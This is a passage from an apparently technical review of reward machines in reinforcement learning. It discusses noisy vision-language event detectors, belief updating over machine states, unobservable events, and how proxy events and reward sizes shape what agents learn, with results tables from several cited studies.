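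The bound is about 88% for the five answers in the road-crossing example and would be 28% for 50 answers. It also assumes that the detector is as accurate on the new images as on the test set. That is doubtful for the robot-arm example, which uses the same thresholds and the same 97.5% figure for colored blocks on a table.

A reward machine could also ignore uncertain labels. Ignoring them would be safer for an open drawer, which the detector can check again on the next frame, than for a pickup in MiniWorld, which lasts only one step.

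## What happens when detectors are wrong?

One wrong label can put a reward machine in a state that doesn't match what the agent has done, and the machine may stay there for the rest of the episode. Researchers limit the damage by tracking a probability for each machine state, called a belief, instead of a single state. In RM-VLM, agents that used a belief opened a drawer and window in 98% of episodes, compared with 59% for agents that treated every label as correct. A simpler belief that didn't account for how the task works did no better than treating every label as correct.

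### How one error can spoil an episode

If a false report of a key moves the DoorKey machine to $u_1$, a correct label on the next frame includes `not_has_key`, which sends the machine back to $u_0$ and cancels the reward. A false report of an open door does more harm because it moves the machine from $u_1$ to $u_2$, and no transition leads back. The policy then receives the instruction to walk to the goal while the door is still closed.

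The designer could add a transition that returns the machine to $u_1$ when the door is closed. This doesn't work for momentary events. If a detector in MiniWorld-Pickup falsely reports that the agent has picked up the red box, the correct labels on the following frames show no pickup, just as they would after a real pickup.

Even a low error rate adds up over an episode. If a detector has a false positive rate of 2% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false advance within 50 frames is

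$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

To bring this below 5%, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

Missing an event in one frame does little harm if the event lasts. If its errors are independent, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% would report an open door within two frames 99% of the time. But if the detector misses a pickup in MiniWorld-Pickup, the reward machine's state permanently lags behind the agent's progress, because the agent can't pick up the same object again.

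### Why errors come in runs

Consecutive frames look almost the same, so whatever misled the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't reliably see a red light because of slush on its camera lens. The labeling procedure can also produce runs of errors. RM-VLM labels only every tenth frame of OGBench-Scene, so one wrong answer can make the labels around it wrong too.

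If errors came in blocks of ten frames, a 50-frame episode would have only five independent chances of a false advance, and the probability calculated above would fall from 64% to about 10%. Checking more frames, however, would also help less. Requiring three positive frames in a row would cut a 2% false positive rate to 0.0008% if errors were independent, but would barely change it if each error lasted ten frames. A method that counts every frame as new evidence will therefore be overconfident when errors come in runs.

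### A belief over machine states

A positive report means less when the event is rare. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of occurring on a given frame, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. After a positive report, the probability that the event occurred is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32.$$

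Even a very accurate detector can leave a lot of doubt about whether an event occurred. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the agent is at a coffee machine. Only two of the office grid's 108 squares have a coffee machine, so a positive report is correct 65% of the time.

If the event in the first example moves a machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, the program can assign 32% to $u_1$ and 68% to $u_0$ instead of choosing one. Parac and Ardon extend this calculation to any reward machine. They write $\tilde{L}$ for the label that the detectors report and $L$ for the true label, which the program doesn't know. For each possible $L$, the update needs three quantities:

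- $P(L \mid u)$, the probability of $L$ when the machine is in state $u$ (the label prior);
- $\delta_u(u, L)$, the state to which $L$ would take the machine;
- $P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$, the probability that the detectors report $\tilde{L}$ when $L$ is true.

The third comes from each detector's true and false positive rates, multiplied together across the propositions. The probability of moving from $u$ to $u'$ and seeing the report $\tilde{L}$ is then

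$$C[u, u', \tilde{L}] = \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']\; P(\tilde{L} \mid L),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To get the new belief $b_t$, the program weights these values by the old belief and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$b_t(u') = \frac{\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\, C[u, u', \tilde{L}]}{\sum_{u''} \sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\, C[u, u'', \tilde{L}]}.$$

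The policy receives the whole belief as input.

The label prior has a large effect on later frames. Suppose the event is a drawer being open, and nobody closes the drawer again. A careless designer might use the 5% prior in both machine states. A better one would notice that the drawer must be open whenever the machine is in $u_1$. These are the resulting beliefs in $u_1$:

| Reports so far | Same 5% prior in both states | Drawer certain to be open in $u_1$ |
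|---|---|---|
| Positive | 32% | 32% |
| Positive, then positive | 54% | 83% |
| Positive, then negative | 33% | 6% |

If the prior is the same in both states, a negative report is equally likely in each, so it can't correct the earlier false alarm. With the better prior, a negative report is strong evidence that the drawer never opened.

When the prior is the same in every state, the formula reduces to an older method called independent belief updating. That method estimates the probability of each true label from the current report alone, then moves that share of the belief along the transitions the label triggers.

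A prior can also link propositions to each other. In Parac and Ardon's example, an agent in GeoGrid has to reach a red object, and the detectors have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Every object has both a color and a shape, so if the detectors report red but no shape, the most likely explanation is a false alarm on an empty cell, and the belief that the agent has succeeded is 6%. If they report red and a circle, the belief is 84%. Without the link between color and shape, it would be about 37% in both cases.

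The belief also determines the reward. At each step, Parac and Ardon give the agent the change in the machine's expected total reward so far. If the drawer machine gives 1 for reaching $u_1$, the agent receives 0.32 after the first positive report. With the better prior, a negative second report lowers the belief to 6%, and the agent receives −0.26. If the machine instead treated the first report as certain, the agent would receive the full 1 and, without a transition back, would keep it.

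### Predicting the machine state directly

Li and colleagues showed in 2022 how independent updating can fail. They treated the true machine state as a hidden part of the environment and studied several ways of acting without access to it:

- **Thresholding** treats a proposition as true if the detector gives it a probability of at least 50%, then follows the machine as usual.
- **Independent belief updating** works as described above.
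- **A recurrent policy** ignores the machine and acts on the history of observations and actions.
- **Reward Machine State Modelling**, their own method, trains a network to predict the belief over machine states directly from that history.

The first test, Mining, was a small grid where a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Going to the depot without gold ended the episode with no reward. The robot had only a probability that each square contained gold. Thresholding worked while the errors were small but failed as soon as it misclassified a square. Independent updating did poorly overall because the robot usually dug in the same square repeatedly. If a square has a 30% chance of containing gold, five digs raise the independent estimate to 83%, although the last four reveal nothing new. A version that accounted for the fact that repeated digs give the same result was much more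 robust.

The next two tests used images and hid part of the environment. In Traffic Light, a car has to pass through an intersection twice without running a red light, but it can see only forwards. If the light is usually green, thresholding records no violation when the car reverses through the intersection, so the agent has an incentive to reverse. In Kitchen, a robot has to make sure that three chores are done. Each has a one-third chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating counts every step outside as another one-third chance, so after ten steps it gives a 98% probability that any given chore is done.

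Thresholding failed completely on Traffic Light, and independent updating failed completely on Kitchen. The recurrent policy did poorly on both. Li and colleagues' method learned about as well as an agent that received the true machine state. Its network can learn that ten steps outside the kitchen give no more information than one step. A formula that handles each label separately cannot represent this.

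This method has two drawbacks. The network needs the correct machine states as training targets, and it predicts the states of only one machine, whereas a detector for "drawer open" works with any machine that uses that proposition. A follow-up, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), develops the approach with more theory and experiments and again reports pitfalls in the naive methods.

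### Learning the machine from noisy labels

All of these methods assume that someone has already written a correct reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption with a method called Prob-IRM, which samples label traces using the probability of each proposition at each step. A logic-programming system then searches for a machine that explains the traces. It penalizes a candidate for each trace it fails to explain and for the length of its rules, so it can treat an odd trace as noise if explaining it would require a more complicated machine.

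The agent trains with the current machine, using independent belief updating. When the machine's predictions no longer match how episodes end, the system learns a new machine and the agent restarts its policy. This requires the agent to know for certain whether each episode reached the goal, hit a dead end or did neither. Parac and colleagues argue that this requirement is reasonable if a person supervises the task, but an agent that relies on a vision-language model for its rewards usually has no supervisor.

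Parać and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in the office grid, with noise levels at which a positive report was correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. When only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy, agents with learned machines often matched agents with handwritten ones in a similar number of episodes. The agents with learned machines fell short at the highest noise level when fetching both coffee and mail, and at the two highest levels when visiting four locations in order.

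With noise on all three sensors in the coffee task, training at the 50% level didn't finish within 24 hours, and the practical limit was about 75%. These percentages are the share of positive reports that are correct, which can be much lower than the sensor's overall accuracy. With two coffee machines on the grid, a sensor that is right 98% of the time gives positive reports that are correct only half the time.

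The same experiments also tested thresholding. When reports were correct 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but agents learned nothing with a threshold of 0.9. Every positive report had an 80% probability, so a threshold accepted either all of them or none. This result favors using a belief mainly because a belief has no threshold to tune.

Parac and colleagues later replaced Prob-IRM's tables of action values with neural networks, which allowed it to handle continuous environments. They report that it still performed about as well as handwritten reward machines and better than recurrent networks without one.

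### How much the belief helped in RM-VLM

Parac and Ardon compared three ways of using the vision-language model's labels: trusting them outright, updating the belief independently, and using the full belief with a state-dependent prior. They also trained agents with correct labels as an upper bound. The table gives mean success rates and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Task | Trust | Independent updating | Full belief | Correct labels |
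|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid** | | | | |
| Three triangles in order | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| The same, repeatedly | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| All six objects, in color order | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Three colors in order, never a triangle | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.00 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
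| **OGBench-Scene** | | | | |
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.17 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.87 ± 0.10 | 0.86 ± 0.06 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 ± 0.12 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.08 |
| **MiniWorld-Pickup** | | | | |
| Three boxes in order | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
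| All six objects, in color order | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Three balls in order, never a box | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.07 |
| Ball, box, another ball | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |

In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, the labels were so accurate that the choice of method hardly mattered. The choice also made little difference for putting the cube in the drawer, since the model detected the cube reliably. The full belief helped on the three tasks that depend on the window, whose detector performed close to chance.

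Based on the published error rates, a report that the cube is in the drawer multiplies the odds that it is there by more than 200. A report of an open drawer multiplies the odds that the drawer is open by about 2.8, and a report of a fully open window multiplies the corresponding odds by only 1.3. The window detector adds so little evidence that the belief about the window has to rely mostly on what is plausible in the current machine state.

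Independent updating uses no such knowledge. It gives a doubtful report less weight, but each such report still moves part of the belief forward, and the method has little means of detecting the mistake later. The agent then receives a vague machine state instead of the definite one that trust would have given it, and both are unreliable. This probably explains why independent updating did no better than trust on any of the OGBench-Scene tasks.

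However, in the comparison on OGBench-Scene, only the machines for the full belief had extra states, such as one for an unlocked drawer; the other two methods used machines without them. These states prevent a false report of an open drawer from completing the task while the drawer is locked. They also let the agent earn shaping rewards for unlocking, which the model detected reliably. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger machines, and Parac and Ardon do not report a test of trust with those machines.

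Labels alone don't explain the gap between 0.53 and 0.97 on closing and locking, since a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same labels and belief.

A language model can supply the label prior. Parac and Ardon asked Gemma whether each lasting proposition is true when the machine enters a given state, and whether a single action can change it there. A program turned the answers into probabilities of 1, $1 - \epsilon$, $\epsilon$ or 0. The result matched the experts' prior in 119 of 120 runs, but only after Parac and Ardon had chosen $\epsilon$ to reproduce the experts' numbers. The match therefore shows that the model could identify the structure of the tasks, but not that it could estimate the probabilities.

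### Adding errors on purpose

A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison because all three methods used the same machines. Parac and Ardon randomly flipped each proposition in correct GeoGrid labels with a fixed probability, in the training data and when they tested the policies. They judged success by the true machine state.

| Flip rate | Episodes with a wrong machine state under trust | Trust | Independent updating | Full belief |
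|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All six objects, in color order** | | | | |
| 0 | 0% | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
| **Three colors in order, never a triangle** | | | | |
| 0 | 0% | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
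| 2% | 37% | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.03 |

Under trust, the success rate on the six-object task falls almost as fast as the share of episodes in which the machine state is correct. It falls much less with the full belief, and the gap between the two methods widens as noise increases.

Independent updating beats trust on the second task once the noise reaches 2%, so a belief without structural knowledge can still help. On the six-object task, it fails completely at the same noise level. That task needs a machine with at least ten states to record which objects the agent has visited, while five are enough for the second task, so the belief can spread over more states. The belief spreads somewhat even when the labels are correct, because the update still assumes small error rates. This may be why independent updating scored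 only 0.91 with no noise.

These results probably overstate how well the full belief would work with a real camera. The artificial errors were independent across propositions and frames, as the full belief's formula assumes, but a camera's errors persist across consecutive frames.

### The labeled data that a belief still needs

The formula requires each detector's true and false positive rates. Parac and Ardon estimated them by comparing the model's labels with correct ones on a small set of recorded episodes. A simulator can supply the correct labels automatically, but for a real robot a person would have to provide them. To estimate a 10% false positive rate to within three percentage points, that person would need to check about 400 independent frames in which the event did not occur. Detectors tend to make the same errors on neighboring frames, so the frames should come from many episodes.

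Rough estimates of the noise rate may be good enough. On the six-object GeoGrid task with 2% noise, the full belief scored 0.79 with the correct rate, 0.79 when it assumed half that rate, and 0.77 when it assumed twice the rate. At 5% noise, halving the rate was still harmless (0.54 compared with 0.52), but doubling it to 10% made the belief too vague for the agent to learn from, and success fell to zero. When the rate is uncertain, a low estimate is therefore safer than a high one, at least in an environment like this one.

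### False positives and false negatives

Whether a false positive or a miss does more harm depends on what the agent can undo. In Mining, a robot that wrongly believes it has gold may go to the depot and end the episode with nothing, while one that fails to detect its gold only makes a few extra moves. For a prohibited event, such as running a red light, a miss hides the violation, while a false positive can end a good episode early. False positives are also a concern during training because an agent may learn to seek them out.

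The experiments above don't settle the question, because they didn't vary the two error rates separately. Parać and colleagues always gave a sensor the same accuracy for present and absent events, and Parać and Ardon flipped true and false propositions at the same rate. GeoGrid's propositions hold in only about 6% of frames on average, so roughly 94% of the flips were false positives. The synthetic results therefore mostly show how well each method handles false positives.

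The same mistake can also count as either kind of error, depending on the task. The vision-language model missed about 60% of the frames in which the window was fully open. These misses are false negatives for a machine that waits for the window to open, but false positives for one that waits for it to close, because its event is "window not open". The false positive rate for the window event was about 30% in the opening task and about 60% in the closing task. The closing task was also the only one on which the full belief fell well short of correct labels. This fits the view that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but the two tasks also differ in their other steps.

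## What can be done about events that cannot be observed?

An agent may be unable to observe an event because the evidence has disappeared, because its sensors don't cover it, or because nothing records it. Each problem has a different remedy:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The event was visible earlier but isn't now | A GeoGrid agent has visited the triangle and moved on | Detect the event when it happens and let the machine state record it |
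| The simulator records the event, but the agent's sensors miss it | Someone has opened a door in another room | Use the simulator for training rewards, and find another source for the machine state at deployment |
| Nothing records the event | A robot has removed the bacteria from a table | Choose a proxy, such as wiping every part of the table |

### Events that were visible earlier

In GeoGrid, an agent that has visited the triangle and left looks the same as one that hasn't been there. The detector only has to report the triangle while the agent is standing on it, because the reward machine's state then records the visit.

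*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) describes two common ways to give a policy memory. Frame stacking gives the policy its last few observations together, and a recurrent neural network learns what to remember. A stack of three frames can't show that the agent picked up an object 100 steps ago. A reward machine can keep track of the pickup without either method, provided the labeling function works.

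Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured the value of this memory on the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle". As in their test of combined and separate queries, the vision-language model estimated progress in 200 optimal episodes. It saw the frames in random order, so it couldn't use their order to work out what had already happened. The table gives the rank correlations with their standard errors:

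| Condition | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.541 ± 0.028 |
| Images in which visited objects turn yellow | 0.878 ± 0.006 |
| Ordinary images, with the episode split at the detected subgoal | 0.986 ± 0.002 |

The yellow markers show the agent's history in the image, but adding them requires changing the environment. The split used the vision-language model's labels to identify when the agent reached the triangle, and the model then estimated progress separately before and after that point.

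Some of the improvement comes directly from the split. If both parts were equally long, ranking every frame in the second part above every frame in the first would give a correlation of about 0.75, even with random estimates within each part. This is still a benefit of memory, because a program can rank the frames this way only if it knows when the agent reached the triangle. However, the experiment measures progress estimates on optimal routes and doesn't test whether an agent learns the task.

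In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, the current image doesn't show which subgoals the agent has completed, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues gave the methods without a reward machine a recurrent policy. RM-VLM's policy had no recurrent network, yet it did much better on every task. This is consistent with the reward machine serving as memory, but RM-VLM also had better rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

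### Events that only the simulator can report

ARM-FM's detector for an open door searches every square of the grid. By default, a MiniGrid agent sees only a 7 × 7 area in front of it, at most 49 of the 256 squares on a 16 × 16 grid, and walls and closed doors block its view. MiniGrid can also provide the whole grid as the observation, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues don't specify which observation their agents received.

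A detector with this extra access can be harmless during training, because the training program computes the rewards and the agent no longer needs them once it has learned its policy. In DoorKey, the access also makes little difference to the machine state. The agent has to face the door to open it, so a detector limited to the agent's view would report the open door at the same step. The machine then moves to $u_2$ and no longer depends on the door.

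Suppose a robot has to wait in a corridor until a colleague opens a laboratory door around the corner. In the simulator, the reward machine's state changes as soon as the door opens, and the policy learns to wait for that change. In a real building, the robot's camera can't see the door from the corridor, so the state never changes and the robot waits forever.

The designer could fit a sensor to the door, or keep two machine states during training. The simulator's labels update the first, which determines the rewards, while labels from the robot's camera update the second, which the policy receives. The robot can then learn to walk around the corner and check. Learning may be harder, because some rewards will arrive before the policy's machine state changes. Similarly, Li and colleagues' method learns to predict the machine state from past observations, with the true machine state as the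 training target.

A designer can also use information during training that won't be available later. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the vision-language model labels complete recordings. Its instructions are to count an object as picked up if the agent walks right up to it and the object never appears again. An agent can't apply this rule while acting, because it depends on future frames. The small classifier that replaces the model sees only two consecutive frames, but it found 98.8% of pickups, compared with 97.0% for the labels it learned from. Two frames are enough because a large object in the first is missing from the second when the agent picks it up. A classifier could not learn to tell whether the laboratory door was open from images of the corridor that looked the same either way.

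Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulators and did not test a policy without access to the simulator's variables. Their results therefore don't show how well the agents would work with only their own sensors.

### Inferring an event from earlier observations

An agent can sometimes infer what it can't observe. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) extends a 2019 conference paper on using reward machines as memory. Its labeling function takes only the agent's observations and actions, so the function can't use hidden parts of the environment.

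The main example is the cookie domain, which has an orange, a green and a blue room connected by a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or blue room, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for eating it.

A reward machine with one state can give this reward, because "the agent just ate a cookie" is one of the propositions. It doesn't help the agent remember where to look, however. A machine with four states does:

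| What the agent observes | Machine state afterwards | What the state means |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the hallway at the start | $u_0$ | There is no cookie |
| It presses the button | $u_1$ | The cookie is in the green or blue room |
| It finds the blue room empty | $u_2$ | The cookie is in the green room |
| It eats the cookie in the green room | $u_0$ | There is no cookie |

A fourth state, $u_3$, means that the cookie is in the blue room. At the third step, the machine records that the cookie is in the green room before the agent has seen it there. The sufficiency condition for rewards doesn't require this information, but the policy needs it to choose the right room.

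Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect if its state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next observation and reward:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_t, u_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward and $u_t$ the machine state. They prove that an optimal policy using a perfect machine is also optimal for the environment, and that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only a finite number of beliefs about the environment.

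The second proof uses a separate proposition for every pair of action and observation. With a smaller vocabulary, a perfect machine may not exist. If the cookie domain had no proposition for seeing a cookie, the blue room would produce the same label whether or not it contained one, so no machine could record that the agent had found the room empty.

### Learning a machine that serves as memory

Toro Icarte and colleagues also learn the machine from experience. The agent first acts at random and collects label traces. A search algorithm then looks for a machine, up to a maximum number of states, that leaves as little doubt as possible about the next label. It minimizes

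$$\sum_t \log \lvert N_{u_t,\sigma_t} \rvert$$

over all the traces, where $N_{u,\sigma}$ is the set of labels that have followed label $\sigma$ in machine state $u$.

For example, an agent in the hallway has six possible next labels: the hallway, the orange room, and the blue or green room, each with or without a cookie. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the green room, this rules out the blue room with a cookie and the green room without one, leaving four labels. The loss for that step falls from $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ to $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

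If the agent later encounters a label that the machine had ruled out, it adds the new trace and searches again. It adopts a new machine only if its objective value is lower than the current machine's, and then learns a new policy from scratch.

They tested the method in three domains with the same layout of rooms, where each movement fails 5% of the time:

- **Cookie:** the agent has 5,000 steps to eat as many cookies as possible.
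- **Symbol:** a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, tells the agent which symbol to visit in another room. The agent receives 1 for the right one and −1 for a wrong one.
- **2-keys:** the agent must open two doors to reach some coffee. Each door needs a different key, the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the keys' locations change between episodes.

Agents with learned reward machines outperformed standard deep reinforcement learning methods, including several that used recurrent networks as memory. This is good evidence that a reward machine can provide useful memory when it has the right events. The result doesn't show how to find those events, because the method requires working event detectors from the start.

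Toro Icarte and colleagues can speed up the search by deleting consecutive repeats of a label, which reduces a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000 labels. This also removes information about how long each label lasted, which matters only if the machine has to infer something from the length of a wait. For example, a robot that had to infer that a kettle had boiled from the time since the kettle was switched on could not do so from the shortened trace.

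Partial observability also complicates using one real step to update the policy for every machine state. If the agent finds a cookie in the green room, that step could not have happened in $u_3$, where the cookie is in the blue room, so using it to update the policy for $u_3$ would teach the agent about an impossible situation. Toro Icarte and colleagues skip an update if the label has never followed the previous label in that machine state, but they note that this doesn't completely remove the bias.

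### When the agent does not know where events occur

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the detectors are correct. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, Verginis and colleagues (2022) instead start with an estimated labeling function and improve it while learning the reward machine and the policy. An office robot might start with only a rough estimate of which room contains the coffee machine.

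Their algorithm keeps a working version of the labeling function and a newer estimate that it updates during each episode. If the current reward machine predicts the wrong rewards for an episode, the algorithm infers a new machine from the episodes that have contradicted its predictions, much as Xu and colleagues' method does. If the newer estimate differs significantly from the working version, the algorithm adopts it and starts learning both the machine and the policy again.

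It also discards the stored episodes, because their labels came from the old estimate. If the robot had wrongly believed that the coffee machine was in the kitchen, its old traces could contain coffee events that never happened. A reward machine inferred from those traces might fit the false events instead of the task.

A higher threshold for a significant change would reduce the number of restarts, which require a lot of extra training, but it could also let the agent keep training despite evidence that its labels may be wrong. The approach also works only if exploration eventually reveals where the events occur.

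### Events that nothing records

Inference has a firm limit. Suppose two histories contain the same observations and actions, but the event happened in only one of them. A detector that receives only those observations and actions must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one. If the event has probability $p$ given what the agent has observed, any yes-or-no detector will be wrong with a probability of at least

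$$\min(p, 1-p).$$

Just after the agent presses the button in the cookie domain, this minimum is 50% for "the cookie is in the green room", assuming both rooms are equally likely, and a larger model would not lower it. The agent can remove the doubt by looking in one room, but a robot that has wiped a table can't see whether any bacteria remain.

When an event can't be observed, the designer has to use a proxy, and its accuracy depends on conditions that may change. In OGBench-Scene, the vision-language model infers that the cube is in the drawer when the cube isn't visible. This works well partly because Parac, Ardon and colleagues render the robot arm as transparent, so it can't hide the cube. A real arm could cover the cube, and the model would then wrongly infer that it was in the drawer.

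Occasional measurements can show how reliable a proxy is. Someone could take laboratory swabs from a sample of wiped tables and calculate how often wiping removed the bacteria. The robot could use the resulting error rates in its belief over machine states, but it still couldn't determine whether a particular table was clean.

### Whether the prompts ask about observability

Neither ARM-FM nor RM-VLM prompts its model to check whether the agent can observe a proposed event. In ARM-FM, the generator must define events as functions of the environment state, and the critic checks that they describe meaningful conditions. An event that only the simulator can detect would pass the critic's check.

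RM-VLM's prompt for choosing propositions describes the scene, which gives the language model some information about what the images show. For MiniWorld-Pickup, the description mentions the first-person view. But the only criterion in the instructions is whether the tasks need a proposition, not whether an image could reveal it. When the vision-language model later labels frames from GeoGrid or OGBench-Scene, it must answer 1 or 0 for each one, with no option for unclear cases.

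RM-VLM's rule against propositions that no task refers to could exclude events that the agent needs for memory. A task such as "eat the cookie" doesn't mention seeing a cookie, so a model that followed the rule would omit the proposition that lets the four-state machine record that a room is empty.

Designers could improve the prompt by asking the model which observation would reveal each event and how long that evidence would remain visible. They could also ask which other observations would help the agent infer events it can't see. If the model could not name any evidence for an event, the designers would know to add a sensor or choose a proxy before training.

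## How do the events and their detectors shape what the agent is rewarded for?

A reward machine can reward, penalize or forbid only what its propositions can express. If an event only approximates what the designer wants, the agent is rewarded for the approximation. The sizes of the rewards also matter. In one of the reward machines printed in ARM-FM, a robot could earn more by repeatedly grasping and releasing an object than by finishing its task.

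### Rules that the vocabulary cannot express

One GeoGrid task is to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while avoiding triangles. Without the experts' propositions for shape, a red triangle and a red circle would both produce the label {`red`}, so the reward machine would have to accept or reject both. If it accepted both, and the agent was equally likely to choose the triangle or the circle of each color, the agent would avoid all three triangles only one time in eight.

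The vocabulary doesn't need a "triangle" proposition if a formula can express the same condition. Every object in GeoGrid is a circle or a triangle, so "a color and not a circle" would work just as well.

A language model can easily leave out a prohibition that nobody wrote down. The prompt Parac and Ardon use for choosing propositions covers states the agent is told to avoid, but it excludes anything the tasks don't need. In OGBench-Scene, the propositions describe only the two locks, the drawer, the window and whether the cube is in the drawer. A robot arm that knocked the cube across the scene on its way to the window would produce the same labels as a careful one. None of the six machines Creus Castanver and colleagues print forbids anything, and their only penalties are for losing progress, such as dropping a key.

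A reward machine may also deter forbidden events only weakly. RM-VLM's prompt for writing the machine sets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for intermediate transitions, with no separate penalty for entering the rejecting state. An agent that steps on a triangle therefore loses only the reward it could still have earned. Before discounting, the expected loss is 0.9 for an agent with a 90% chance of finishing but 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. If the triangles represented something dangerous, the designer would want a fixed penalty as well.

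### Events that stand in for something else

In BlockedUnlockPickup, a ball blocks a locked door. The agent has to move the ball, fetch a key, unlock the door and pick up a box in the next room. The machine has no event for an unblocked door. It uses `has_ball` as a proxy, and the proxy fails if the agent puts the ball back. An agent in MiniGrid can carry only one object, so it has to put the ball down somewhere before it can take the key. Here is what happens if it chooses the wrong place:

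| What happens | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up the ball | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0.2 |
| Agent puts the ball back in front of the door | $u_1$ | 0 |
| Agent picks up the key | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0.2 |
| Agent drops the key to free its hands | $u_2 \to u_1$ | −0.3 |
| Agent moves the ball out of the way | $u_1$ | 0 |
| Agent picks up the key again | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0.2 |
| Agent unlocks the door | $u_2 \to u_3$ | 0.2 |
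| Agent picks up the box | $u_3 \to u_4$ | 1.0 |

The total is 1.5, compared with 1.6 for an agent that put the ball somewhere sensible. The machine penalizes the mistake, but only when the agent starts to correct it. An agent that has not yet learned what comes next could therefore learn to hold on to the key.

The proxy does little damage overall because the ball blocks the door, and the agent can't earn the next reward after the key until the door is clear. Creus Castanver and colleagues report near-perfect results on this task. The model could have avoided the proxy, since its code can look up any square of the grid, including the one in front of the door.

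A bad proxy at the end of a machine is more serious because no later event can compensate for it. The UnlockToUnlock machine has two ways to finish from state $u_4$:

- `entered_goal_room` leads to $u_5$, with a reward of 0.3.
- `got_ball` leads to $u_5$, with a reward of 1.

The detector for the first event tests only whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns. No transition leaves $u_5$, so an agent that enters those columns and then picks up the ball receives 0.3 from the machine and never the reward of 1. If the ball is well inside the room, the agent has to enter before it can reach the ball, so it cannot earn the larger reward.

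An agent trained only on this machine's rewards would have no reason to do anything after entering the columns. ARM-FM adds the environment's own reward, which probably explains why its agent still learned the task. Creus Castanver and colleagues report that the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards, and its success rate on the real objective then rose sharply. The designer could fix the machine by making the room event lead to an intermediate state in which picking up the ball still earns 1.

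### When intermediate rewards change the best policy

Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their intermediate rewards do not change which policy is best. Their proposition has two conditions:

- No loop through the machine's states has a positive total reward.
- The final reward is greater than everything the agent can collect without finishing.

If both hold, they claim, a policy that is optimal with the machine's rewards is also optimal for the original task, which gives a reward only at the goal. They state that the proposition holds for all the machines in their paper. The printed rewards can be added up to check this:

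| Machine | Largest total around a loop | Intermediate rewards, each collected once | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 |
| KeyCorridor | No loops | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Craftium | No loops | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta-World | +0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

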